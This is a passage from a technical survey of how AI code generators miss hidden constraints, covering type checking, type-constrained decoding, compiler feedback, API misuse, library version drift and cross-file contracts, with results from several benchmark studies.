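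The look-alike examples helped much less with search. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy at finding related programs in xCodeEval from 32.5 to 42.3 percent, and adding the look-alike examples raised it only to 43.4 percent. xCodeEval wasn't built around near-copies, so the result doesn't show how much these examples would help on ExecRetrieval.

### Correct code from another project

A search can also return code that has no bug but suits a different project. Suppose one project has a `remove_duplicates` function that keeps a single copy of each value and passes all its tests. In a project that needs to drop every value that appears more than once, including the first copy, the same function is a specification mismatch. Its vector is the same for both projects, because the embedding model computes it from the snippet alone. The new project's needs can affect the ranking only through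 the request, so a constraint the request leaves out has no effect on the ranking.

Similarity search can miss a constraint even when the request states it. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), the request was for a file's name without its extension, and the search matched a description of code that gets the file name but ignores the condition about the extension.

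The generating model may correct such a snippet or copy the problem. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (2025) found that when models wrote code for an existing project, similar snippets often introduced noise, while the surrounding code and information about available functions helped considerably. Some adaptations are also harder for models than others. *Evaluating LLMs on Java Code Snippet Adaptation Using a Mutation-Injection Framework* (2026) cites a gap of roughly 20 percent between the easiest and hardest kinds, even with explicit instructions about what to change. Without such instructions, the model has to infer the changes from the surrounding code.

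*Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) recommends leaving out retrieved code that seems to conflict with the request. It also treats type errors as a possible sign that a retrieved template doesn't fit the task. Neither precaution would catch the wrong `remove_duplicates`, because it fits the words of the request and returns a list, just as the right version would. Its original tests wouldn't catch it either, since they check what the first project needed. A test written for the new project would catch it, for example one that passes `[7, 7]` to the function and expects an empty list.

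## Hidden constraints on types and inputs, and what type checking catches

A type checker wouldn't have caught the wrong `remove_duplicates` either, since both versions take a list and return one. Types can specify other details that a task description leaves open, such as whether a list may contain text, and a checker can then check every program against those types without running it. But ordinary types can't express many common constraints on inputs, and somebody has to write down the ones they can.

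### Six constraints on one function

Suppose the task description is "Drop the lowest share of the scores and return the weighted average of the rest." A model might write this:

```python
def trimmed_mean(scores, weights, share):
    drop = int(len(scores) * share)
    del scores[:drop]
    del weights[:drop]
    total = sum(s * w for s, w in zip(scores, weights))
    return total / sum(weights)
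```

With the scores `[50, 70, 90, 100]`, four weights of 1 and a share of 0.25, the function drops the 50 and correctly returns about 86.7. But the code relies on constraints that are missing from the description.

| Constraint | What happens without it | Can an ordinary type express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every score is a number | `None` for a missed exam causes an error | Yes |
| The scores are in ascending order | `[90, 50, 70, 100]` gives 73.3, because the function drops the 90 | No |
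| There is at least one score | An empty list causes a division by zero | Yes, but awkwardly |
| The share is at least 0 and less than 1 | A share of −0.25 gives 100 | No |
| There are as many weights as scores | A fifth weight of 1 gives 65 | Only if the inputs are redesigned |
| The function may modify the lists | The caller's list has lost the 50 | Yes |

Three of these violations produce a wrong number without any error, and a fourth changes the caller's data while returning the right answer.

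A programmer can state two of the constraints by changing the first line:

```python
def trimmed_mean(scores: Sequence[float], weights: Sequence[float],
                 share: float) -> float:
```

The checker now rejects a call whose list contains `None`. It also rejects both `del` lines, because `Sequence` is a type for collections that the function only reads. A requester who wanted the lists shortened in place would write `list[float]` instead, and the checker would accept the `del` lines. Python ignores these annotations when it runs the program, so they only have an effect if someone runs the checker.

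Redesigning the inputs lets types enforce more constraints. If the function takes a single list of score-and-weight pairs, there can't be more weights than scores. In TypeScript, `[number, ...number[]]` means one number followed by any number of others, which excludes the empty list. Order and range are harder to enforce because `[50, 70]` and `[70, 50]` have the same type, and so do 0.25 and −0.25.

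### Refinement and dependent types

A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. The share in `trimmed_mean` could have the type

{s : float | 0 ≤ s < 1},

meaning a number s that is at least 0 and less than 1. *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) describes how this works in Liquid Haskell, an extension of the Haskell language. The checker turns such conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether formulas of this kind can be true. A call with −0.25 then fails before the program runs. If the share comes from a user, the program has to test it first, and the checker accepts the call only where the test has succeeded. *Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference* (2026) cites similar systems for Rust, Java, Scala and TypeScript.

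The solver's model of numbers can differ from the computer's. Liquid Haskell treats whole numbers as unlimited and decimals as exact real numbers. If a program should drop a 0.29 share of 100 scores, exact arithmetic gives 29, but Python's `int(100 * 0.29)` gives 28 because of rounding. A proof based on exact arithmetic would miss this difference.

Dependent types can also express a relation between two arguments, because a type can depend on a value. *Mechanising Denotational Semantics in Agda* (2026) gives the notation used in Agda, a programming language that is also a tool for writing proofs. A function type `(x : A) → B` takes a value x of type A, and the result type B can depend on x. The averaging function could have this type:

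```agda
trimmedMean : (n : ℕ) → Vec Float (suc n) → Vec Float (suc n) → Share → Float
```

Here `ℕ` is the type of whole numbers from 0 up, and `Vec Float (suc n)` is a list of n + 1 decimal numbers. Because both lists have this type, they are never empty and always have the same length. `Share` would be a type that pairs a number with a proof that it is in range.

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely programmers can state what they want, illustrates dependent types with matrix multiplication. The compiler rejects code unless the number of columns in the first matrix matches the number of rows in the second. This removes underspecification only about the dimensions, though according to the essay it removes the underspecification completely. For two square matrices of the same size, `multiply(a, b)` and `multiply(b, a)` both pass the check but usually give different results.

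The essay also acknowledges that a complete formal specification is often harder to write than the program. Models can help write its conditions but may leave some out. In one example from *VERINA* (2025), the description required one list to be a subset of another, but the model's precondition accepted any input. An easier approach is to check the conditions when the program runs, as EvalPlus does with the inputs to its benchmark tasks.

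### A type checker on MBPP task 294

MBPP task 294 asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes types of data, and its tests expect the largest integer. The two readings can be given the same signature:

```python
def max_integer(values: list[int | float | str]) -> int:
    return max(v for v in values if isinstance(v, int))

def max_number(values: list[int | float | str]) -> int:
    return max(v for v in values if isinstance(v, (int, float)))
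```

The checker accepts `max_integer`, because only integers pass the `isinstance` filter. It rejects `max_number`, which could return a decimal although its signature declares a return type of `int`. If both signatures declare `float` instead, the checker accepts both functions, because Python's typing rules allow an integer wherever a `float` is expected.

One word in the signature therefore rules out the unintended reading, but only if the requester has already decided that decimals don't count. If the requester wants the largest number of any kind, `-> int` rejects the right program. A model that writes its own signature will probably declare `float` to match its code, and the checker will then confirm only that the code and the signature agree.

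Even the right return type leaves room for mistakes. `max_integer` still returns `True` for `['a', 0, True]`, because Python counts truth values as integers. A model could also satisfy the checker by converting the result:

```python
def max_converted(values: list[int | float | str]) -> int:
    return int(max(v for v in values if isinstance(v, (int, float))))
```

For `['a', 3, 4.5]`, this returns 4, which isn't in the list and is wrong under either reading. The checker enforces the signature, which requires the result to be an integer but doesn't require it to come from the list.

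TypeScript can't distinguish the two readings this way, because its ordinary `number` type covers both whole numbers and decimals. *Unreliable in Practice* (2026), a study of errors in generated code, warns more generally that the same code can appear correct in one language and have hidden faults in another.

### Type-constrained decoding

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, used constrained decoding to enforce TypeScript's type rules. Let L be the set of well-typed programs, and s the text generated so far. The software accepts a new token t if some further text s′ exists such that

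s + t + s′ ∈ L,

where + joins pieces of text. An ordinary checker can't decide this, because an unfinished program is nearly always invalid as it stands. The method has these steps:

1. The software samples a token as usual.
2. A prefix automaton reads the token one character at a time. Its states record which part of the program is unfinished, which variables exist and what their types are. By design, every state it can reach leads to at least one complete, well-typed program.
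3. If the context requires a particular type, such as text for a function's argument, the software searches for a way to get from the current expression to that type. The search treats types as points on a map. Operators, function calls and accesses to a value's built-in members are the roads between them.
4. If the search finds no route, the software sets the token's probability to zero and samples another. It doesn't need to run the model again for this.
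5. The software accepts the end-of-sequence token only once the program is complete and well-typed.

Their example comes from an MBPP task about checking whether a string represents an integer. CodeLlama 34B, a 2023 model, had written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) &&
    parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` converts text to a whole number, so its first argument must be a string, but `num` is a number.

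| Next piece of text | Syntax check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Rejects | Rejects | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Accepts | Rejects | No variable is called `number` |
| `()` | Accepts | Rejects | `num` isn't a function |
| `, 10)` | Accepts | Rejects | `num` isn't a string |
| `.toString()` | Accepts | Accepts | The result is a string |

Without constraints, the model continued with `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With constraints, the search found that numbers have a `toString` member that returns a string when called. The model used `toString` and completed the program correctly, according to Mündler and colleagues.

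The type error was harmless. TypeScript programs run as JavaScript, where `parseInt` automatically converts a number to text, so the rejected argument would have given the same result. The type check also does not address whether an empty string counts as an integer, which could matter to the requester. If the line compares the result of `parseInt` with `num`, which is the natural way to finish it, the function returns `true` for an empty string because JavaScript converts an empty string to 0.

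Another of their examples shows how little a type may require. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function that searches for a number's largest divisor in a loop but returns nothing if the loop finds none. Because the signature requires a number, the software forced the model to write another statement. The model added `return 1`, but the type checker would also have accepted `return 42`.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. On average, 94 percent of the compilation errors were type errors and 6 percent were syntax errors. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, type constraints cut compilation errors by an average of 75.3 percent on HumanEval and 52.1 percent on MBPP. Perfect syntax checking would have removed only 9.0 and 4.9 percent of them, respectively.

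The effect on correctness was much smaller. For programs written from descriptions, the share that passed the tests rose by 3.5 percent in relative terms. For translations from Python, the paper gives both 5.0 and 5.5 percent, and its detailed results average 5.0. Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model, improved from 79.6 to 81.8 percent on HumanEval and from 76.3 to 76.6 percent on MBPP.

Type-constrained decoding works best on programs that would otherwise fail visibly. The constraints made 21 more programs from Qwen2.5 32B compile, and 15 of those passed the tests. The other six compiled but failed the tests, so a user who only compiled the code would have lost the warning that a compiler error gives.

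Software can also enforce properties other than types during generation. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users define their own rules about a program's structure. In its introductory example, the model has to write a sum of odd integers with an even total. After `1+2`, the tool rejects another `+`, because the sum would then include the even number 2, but it allows another `2`, because the model could still write `1+221`. The paper also uses the tool to keep a program equivalent to a reference solution, which is a much stronger requirement than a type but only works when a reference solution already exists.

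### When the constraints are too strict

In June 2026, Biagiola and colleagues tested the same type-constraining software on the same six models and got the opposite result for correctness. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed the tests in each study. The 2026 figures are for temperature 1.0, where the unconstrained results are closest overall to the 2025 results.

| Model | 2025, unconstrained | 2025, constrained | 2026, unconstrained | 2026, constrained |
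|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |

The differences in the 2026 study were statistically significant for every model and temperature, except for Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama 34B at 1.0. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to an overly strict constrainer, the part of the software that accepts or rejects tokens. It supports only part of TypeScript and rejects valid programs that use other features, such as imports and user-defined types.

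One missing feature is the forward reference, where code calls a function defined later in the file. In a task about counting palindromes, an unconstrained model called `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. In the constrained run, the function was not yet defined, so the constrainer blocked the call after the letters `is`. The model completed them as `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks for invalid numbers. It then wrote a helper function that it never called, so the program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other runs, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it reached the time or token limit.

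The constrainer would have rejected 982 (23 percent) of the 4,231 programs that compiled when Gemma 2 2B wrote them without constraints.

A short calculation shows why it matters whether the constrainer rejects valid programs. Let M(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) be the probability that the model gives to token tᵢ after the earlier ones, and Zᵢ the total probability of all the tokens that the constrainer allows at that point. If every token of a program passes the check, the probability of generating that program is

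∏ M(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) / Zᵢ.

Without constraints, a program's probability is the same product without the Zᵢ. Since Zᵢ is never more than 1, the constraints can't make a program less likely if all its tokens are allowed. A constrainer that never rejects valid code therefore can't reduce the chance of a correct program, apart from the effect of time and token limits. But if the constrainer rejects one token of a correct program, that program's probability falls to zero.

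Token-by-token type constraints can still lead a model to a poor program, even when they are enforced perfectly. Suppose a model starts a program in way A 90 percent of the time and in way B 10 percent of the time. After A, only 1 percent of its continuations are well-typed, and all of those give wrong programs. After B, every continuation is well-typed and correct. The constraints allow A because it can be completed as a well-typed program, so the model still starts with A 90 percent of the time and is then forced into one of the rare well-typed continuations. Only 10 percent of the resulting programs are correct. If the software instead generates whole programs and discards those that fail the type check, about 92 percent of the remaining programs are correct (0.1 / 0.109), but it has to generate about nine programs for each one it keeps.

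This distortion is a known weakness, but *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that developers still use the technique widely because it is simple. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) argues for teaching models the type rules during training instead, because rejecting tokens doesn't help a model choose better among well-typed programs.

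To isolate the effect of strictness, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a configuration file format with a grammar simple enough to enforce completely. They compared the full grammar with versions that forbid some valid feature. Each model wrote ten documents for each of 100 tasks, and the table shows the percentage that exactly matched the reference solution.

| Rules during generation | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
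|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Full TOML grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The full grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made many syntax errors. It didn't help the largest, which made hardly any. Forbidding comments made no difference, but forbidding a single optional space reduced the largest model's score by 97 percent, and nearly all of its attempts ran into the time or token limit. People normally write `name = value` with spaces, so the rule repeatedly forced the model to write text to which it assigned very low probability.

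The experiment is good evidence that small, harmless-looking restrictions can cause serious harm, but it tested restrictions on syntax rather than types. Neither study had a type constrainer that accepts all of TypeScript.

Training a model to avoid the unsupported features helped only partly. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded two models for writing programs that the type constrainer accepts. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0 percent. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap between the two scores almost disappeared, but only because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7 to 32.8 percent.

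### Why the two studies disagree

The two results are compatible because the studies applied the constraints to different programs. Mündler and colleagues' software didn't cover all of TypeScript, so to estimate what full coverage would achieve, they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the constraints only to regenerate the others. A program that doesn't compile always fails the tests, so this procedure could raise the pass rate but never lower it.

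Only 17 of Qwen2.5 32B's 636 HumanEval programs had compilation errors, so even perfect regeneration would have added less than three percentage points. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraints to every program, including the large majority that would have compiled without them. Many of these programs used features that the constrainer rejects, and the resulting losses outweighed the gains.

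The 2025 procedure generates a program freely, compiles it, and turns on the constraints for a second attempt only if the program doesn't compile. This is still a sensible way to use the software. But the 2025 comparison doesn't show how much the constraints themselves contribute, because a second attempt without them would also have fixed some of the failed programs.

### Compiler feedback during generation

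Coding agents usually rely on the ordinary compiler instead. They compile the finished program, give the model any error messages and let it try again. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), access to a compiler reduced the number of faulty solutions from 948 to 334. But *Unreliable in Practice* found that arguments of the wrong type were among the errors that repeated prompting fixed least often.

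Feedback on a finished program arrives late, when a single early mistake can already have caused many others. Constrained decoding rejects tokens early, but it doesn't explain why and can't change the earlier text. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies don't usually provide for their closed models. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, July 2026) combined early checks with ordinary error messages for programs in Rust, a language with especially strict rules about which code may modify data.

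In their example, the model has to remove a fixed-size header from a message and format the rest. With new names and a header of 8 bytes, the code begins like this:

```rust
fn describe(message: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &message[..8];
    message.drain(..8);
    let urgent = header.
```

In Rust, the type `&mut String` makes it explicit that the function may modify the caller's message. The second line makes `header` refer to the first 8 bytes of the message, the third deletes them, and the fourth uses `header`. Rust forbids modifying a value if later code uses a reference created before the change.

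A constrained decoder for Rust would reject only the final dot. The real mistake is two lines earlier, so the model would have to continue with some unlikely code that doesn't use `header`. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead check the partial program with a tool that they call a sealor:

1. The sealor turns the partial program into a complete one by closing open brackets and adding placeholders for missing values.
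2. The standard Rust compiler checks the result.
3. If it reports an error, the software stops the model and shows it the partial program with the error message.
4. The model starts again. In the example, it makes `header` a separate copy of the text, which solves the problem.

The sealor is designed never to reject a partial program that the model could still complete. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved this property for a small language modelled on Rust and gave a less formal argument for Rust itself. As a result, the sealor is sometimes too lenient. If the program calls an unknown function, for example, the sealor allows the call for the time being, because the definition may come later. This avoids the problem that the TypeScript constrainer had with `isPalindrome`.

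Seven models were tested on two difficult tasks, translating C libraries into Rust and writing small programs with recently changed library functions. Without feedback, an average of 65.9 percent of the programs didn't compile. Feedback on finished programs reduced this to 20.7 percent, and adding feedback during generation reduced it to 13.1 percent. Feedback on finished programs took an average of 233 seconds longer than generation without feedback. Adding feedback during generation cut the extra time to 135 seconds, because the models spent less time on files that couldn't compile.

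Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary feedback on finished programs. Early feedback gave the highest share of correct programs in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and task, but the gains were uneven. On the library task, the share rose from 53.3 to 71.7 percent for GLM 5.2 and only from 85.0 to 86.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and it fell from 48.3 to 41.7 percent for the small Qwen 3.5 9B.

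Subtracting the programs that failed to compile and those that passed the tests leaves the programs that compiled but were wrong. These are the results for the translation task:

| Model and feedback | Doesn't compile | Compiles but fails tests | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, none | 51.8% | 16.2% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, after and during generation | 2.6% | 35.1% | 62.3% |
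| GPT-5.3 Codex, none | 46.1% | 18.4% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, after and during generation | 1.8% | 36.4% | 61.8% |

Compiler feedback nearly doubled the share of correct programs for both models, but it also roughly doubled the share that compiled and were wrong. On average across all seven models, that share rose from about 13 percent to about 35 percent. Many of these failures are probably ordinary translation errors, since the original C code described the intended behaviour in detail. But a user who only compiled the code would have had no warning that more than a third of the compiling programs from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex were wrong.

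## Hidden constraints on how code is used

A compiler checks that the types in a program match, but many rules about how to use a function aren't part of its type. One function may have to run before another, or a caller may have to release memory after using it. These constraints are usually outside the function the model is writing, in a library's documentation, another file or the habits of the project's programmers.

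### Correct types in the wrong order

*jansson* is a C library for the JSON data format. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes a bug from the part of its code that runs when the library fails to add an entry to a JSON object:

```c
if (ours)
    jsonp_free(key);
set_error(s, "<internal>", "Unable to add key \"%s\"", key);
goto error;
```

The variable `key` is a pointer, which holds the memory address of the entry's name. `jsonp_free` gives that memory back, and `set_error` then reads the name from the same address to build an error message. Every line type-checks, because freeing the memory doesn't change the pointer's type. But other data may already have replaced the name, so the message could contain nonsense or the program could crash. The developers fixed the bug by changing the order:

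```c
set_error(s, "<internal>", "Unable to add key \"%s\"", key);
if (ours)
    jsonp_free(key);
goto error;
```

A protocol checker is a tool that enforces rules about order. It keeps track of an object's state along each path through the program and reports any step that the state doesn't allow. This table is enough for `key`:

| State of `key` | Reading it | Freeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated | Stays allocated | Becomes freed |
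| Freed | Error | Error |

If `ours` is true, the original code frees `key` and then reads it, which is an error. If `ours` is false, it only reads `key`, which is allowed. A test would reveal the bug only if it made the library fail to add an entry while `ours` was true. Even then the test might pass, because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while.

The table doesn't fully specify the intended behaviour. Deleting the call to `jsonp_free` would also satisfy it, but the program would leak memory every time the error occurred. Preventing the leak requires a second rule, that `key` must eventually be freed whenever `ours` is true.

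Chong and colleagues gave three models the file and the developers' description of the change, "Fix a use after free". None fixed the bug. GPT-4o kept the wrong order and added a line that lowers the reference count of a value that doesn't have one. Ministral3 14B replaced the jump to the error-handling code with steps that do the same thing, and Qwen3-Coder 30B changed nothing.

### Misused library calls

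Libraries also have usage constraints. A library's application programming interface (API) consists of the functions it offers to other programs and the rules for calling them. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, studied how models misuse APIs when they complete existing code. They took 3,000 API calls in Python and 3,000 in Java from public GitHub projects and hid either the method's name or its arguments. They then had StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and a 2024 version of GitHub Copilot each fill in the missing part.

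Qwen2.5-Coder reproduced the original method name in 85.4 percent of the Python cases and 61.2 percent of the Java cases. StarCoder did so in 75.6 and 44.3 percent, and Copilot in 63.7 and 53.1 percent. A different name can also be correct, so two programmers inspected completions that didn't match and sorted the misuses into four classes. The table gives Qwen2.5-Coder's results as percentages of the completions that didn't match.

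| Class | Example | Python methods | Python arguments | Java methods | Java arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: a real call that doesn't suit the task | Taking absolute values instead of a vector's length | 23.6 | 6.5 | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination: an invented method or argument | Calling a method `setCubic` that doesn't exist | 29.4 | 23.0 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| Missing item | Leaving out a required argument | 8.1 | 25.4 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
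| Redundancy | Calling `initialize()` after a method that already does this | 6.4 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| No misuse | A different but acceptable call | 32.5 | 34.4 | 30.5 | 43.0 |

Combining these shares with the match rates gives a rough misuse rate over all completions. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder's method names is about 10 percent in Python and 27 percent in Java. The highest rate is about 46 percent, for StarCoder's Java method names.

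A real call that doesn't suit the task can be a specification mismatch, unlike a call to an invented method, and is more likely to go unnoticed. Zhuo and colleagues mention wrong call order as a typical error, but none of their four classes covers it. They also left out calls that are merely outdated, because one can't tell from a short piece of code which version of a library the project uses. Their rates therefore don't include mistakes like the one in jansson.

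Zhuo and colleagues cite a higher figure from RobustAPI, a 2023 benchmark in which GPT-4 misused an API in 62 percent of cases when answering programming questions about 18 common Java APIs. The lower rates in the later study don't show that models improved, because filling in one name or one set of arguments gives a model fewer chances to break a rule than writing a whole answer. Neither study gave models the tools that today's coding agents use to look up documentation and run code.

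Zhuo and colleagues propose Dr.Fix, a series of prompts that has a model look for a misuse, classify it, explain it and then correct it. On 170 misused Java methods, GPT-4o restored the original code 52 times with a simple repair prompt and 96 times with Dr.Fix. It still restored 92 without the list of classes, so most of the gain came from splitting the work into steps. Dr.Fix also reduced false alarms, raising the share of correct snippets that GPT-4o recognised as correct from 3 percent with the simple prompt to 84 percent. But it still flagged about one correct snippet in six, which would be tiresome on a large project.

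### Library versions

A function call that works in one version of a library can be wrong in the next. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) has 328 Python tasks that each specify the version to use. In one, the model must draw a violin plot, which shows how data are distributed, using version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library and scaling the smoothing by 1.5. GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5`, but that version replaces `bw` with two parameters, `bw_method` for choosing the amount of smoothing and `bw_adjust` for scaling it.

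The largest commercial models in the study, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed the hidden tests on about 48 to 51 percent of tasks. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training and confused one version with another. Seeing the error from a failed test raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5 to 63.4 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 44.2 to 70.4 percent. Documentation for the relevant functions raised GPT-4.1's score less, to 58.5 percent.

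*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., June 2026) found a smaller gap in newer models, using 29 versions of the scientific Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones. Adding the required version to the prompt made no measurable difference. Adding documentation text with the function's name removed improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but part of this gain probably came from telling the model what the missing call should do.

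The models in that experiment had no tools, whereas an agent could check which version is installed. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent would check only if it noticed a gap in its knowledge, and an old call that still runs gives it no reason to check.

Models don't always write code for the requested library version, even when the request begins with it. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) asked 17 models for programs that use Qiskit, a library for quantum computing. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 72.0 percent of attempts for version 0.43 (2023), 43.3 percent for version 1.3 (2024), and 85.3 percent for version 2.0 (2025). GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's Codex tool, succeeded in only 25.3 percent of its attempts for version 1.3. When Rasyidi and Faiz ran those same GPT-5.4 programs on version 2.0, 69.3 percent passed,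 so the model had often written code that suited the newer version better.

The low scores for version 1.3 may partly reflect strict marking. Rasyidi and Faiz failed any program that triggered a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature is due for removal, even if the program otherwise ran correctly. These warnings account for 284 of Claude Opus 4.7's 485 failures across all versions. The tests can also pass incorrect programs, because they check that a program runs and returns the right kind of object but not that its quantum circuit is correct.

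In these experiments, code for the wrong library version contradicts the task description. In ordinary work, people seldom mention the version. A project usually has a file that lists its libraries and their versions, but the constraint stays hidden from a model that doesn't read the file.

### What other files expect

Code in one file often relies on details of another, such as the names of fields or the meaning of an error code. In another jansson task from Chong and colleagues, the description asked for a function that returns the number of elements in a JSON object, or 0 if the input isn't a JSON object. All three models wrote functions that returned 0 for a wrong input, as described, but the developers' own version returned −1. If other code tests for −1, it won't detect the error when it calls the models' version.

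The compiler accepts either value. C allows −1 here although the function's declared return type can't hold negative numbers, and converts it to a very large positive number. The compiler rejected the models' code because each model had used a function or field that didn't exist, not because of the return value.

In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) built a tool to find inconsistencies across a whole project. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, to generate 336 changes for 60 tasks from ten Python and TypeScript projects. The tool reported 67 structural failures across 42 of the changes.

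| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing resources or results | 29 | A function promises a result, but one path through it returns nothing |
| Contracts between files | 18 | One file supplies `user_name` and another reads `username` |
| Configuration | 12 | The code reads a setting that no project file declares |
| Packages | 3 | The code imports a package that the project doesn't list |
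| Internal functions | 3 | A call doesn't match the function's declaration |
| Unresolved names | 2 | The code imports a name that doesn't exist |

The tool represents the project as graphs, which are networks of connected items. One graph links functions to the functions they call, another links files to the files they import, and others cover settings, data fields and web addresses. The configuration check is the easiest to follow:

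1. It finds every place where the new code reads a setting in a way that fails if the setting is missing, such as `os.environ["API_KEY"]` in Python.
2. It discards those where the code handles the resulting exception, checks for the setting first or supplies a default.
3. It collects all the settings that the project's configuration files declare.
4. It reports any setting that is still on the first list but not on the second.

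The check on contracts between files also compares sets. It compares the fields that one function supplies with the fields that a function in another file reads from it, and reports any that are read but not supplied. A type checker may miss such a mismatch if the data pass between the files as plain text or in a loosely typed container.

Mothukuri and Parizi ran type checkers, tests, security scanners and simple pattern searches on the same code. The type checkers found two of the 67 failures, and the other methods found none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 67 are the tool's own findings, so the comparison leaves out any failures that tests would catch and the tool would miss. The projects' libraries also hadn't been installed at the time of the evaluation, so the tests probably didn't exercise much of the new code. They checked 20 of the findings individually by hand.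 For the other 47, they refined the detection rules until no known false alarms remained.

Some of the rules are also too strict for ordinary projects. The tool reported four undeclared settings in a public web application, including a secret key for its database. Developers normally keep secret keys out of public files and set them on the server, so the application may work correctly. The tool also treats the name a Python program imports as the package's name in the public registry, which is wrong for common packages such as PyYAML, imported as `yaml`. Both problems could inflate the count in a further test on 43 public projects written largely by AI, where the tool reported 1,152 findings, 474 of them about packages.

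Giving the models the files that the real change had needed eliminated configuration failures in the main experiment. There were 12 in the 264 changes generated with less suitable context and none in the 72 generated with those files. But those 72 changes still had 18 failures of other kinds, so having the right files wasn't enough to prevent every failure.

### Patches that pass the project's tests

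A project's own tests seem like a natural place to record what the rest of the code expects. Chong and colleagues examined this using 212 small changes from the histories of eight C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. For each change, GPT-4o, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder received the file and the developers' description, and each had one attempt at writing the patch. Two doctoral students then compared every patch with the developers' version and traced what it would do with relevant inputs.

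GPT-4o wrote 212 patches, of which 69 were judged correct. The share judged correct ranged from 13.3 percent on FFmpeg to 60 percent on jansson and the data-structure library Collections-C. Tests could be run on 143 of the patches, and 124 of those passed. On FFmpeg, all 56 tested patches passed, but only 10 of the 75 FFmpeg patches were correct, so at least 46 of the passing patches were wrong. Adding up the same comparison across all projects shows that at least 69 of the 124 passing patches were wrong.

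Patches could pass the tests without fixing the bug mainly because the tests checked old behaviour. Developers often fixed a bug without adding a test for it, so tests that had passed with the bug present still passed if the model failed to remove it. A patch that changes nothing can also pass, and GPT-4o returned eight such patches for FFmpeg.

A function in libhl, a library of data structures, counts the users of each item. It has to release one item before returning an error and another before retrying. In one partial fix, GPT-4o added only the first release, so the function would still leak memory each time it retried, though its results would stay the same.

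Many of the failures in the study are unsuccessful bug fixes rather than violations of a usage constraint. The models were also old or small and couldn't try again after an error, so we can infer little about current agents from their success rates.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) tested ten models on 280 sequences of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation, so the agent had the code from earlier requests but no memory of them. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84.0 percent of requests and GPT-6 Astra 75.2 percent. But in 22.9 percent of its sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 broke a test that had previously passed, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 35.1 percent. The broken test was usually for an earlier request in the same sequence. By then, that request's requirements were a hidden constraint, unless the agent could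 recover them from the code or from tests it had left behind.

### Who writes the rule

Any tool that checks how code is used needs a rule to enforce, and different people have to supply it.

| Rule | Who can write it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Don't read memory after freeing it | Developers of analysis tools, once for all C programs | The tool has to work out which functions free memory |
| Use `bw_adjust` instead of `bw` | The library's maintainers, as a warning | Older versions of the library don't contain the warning |
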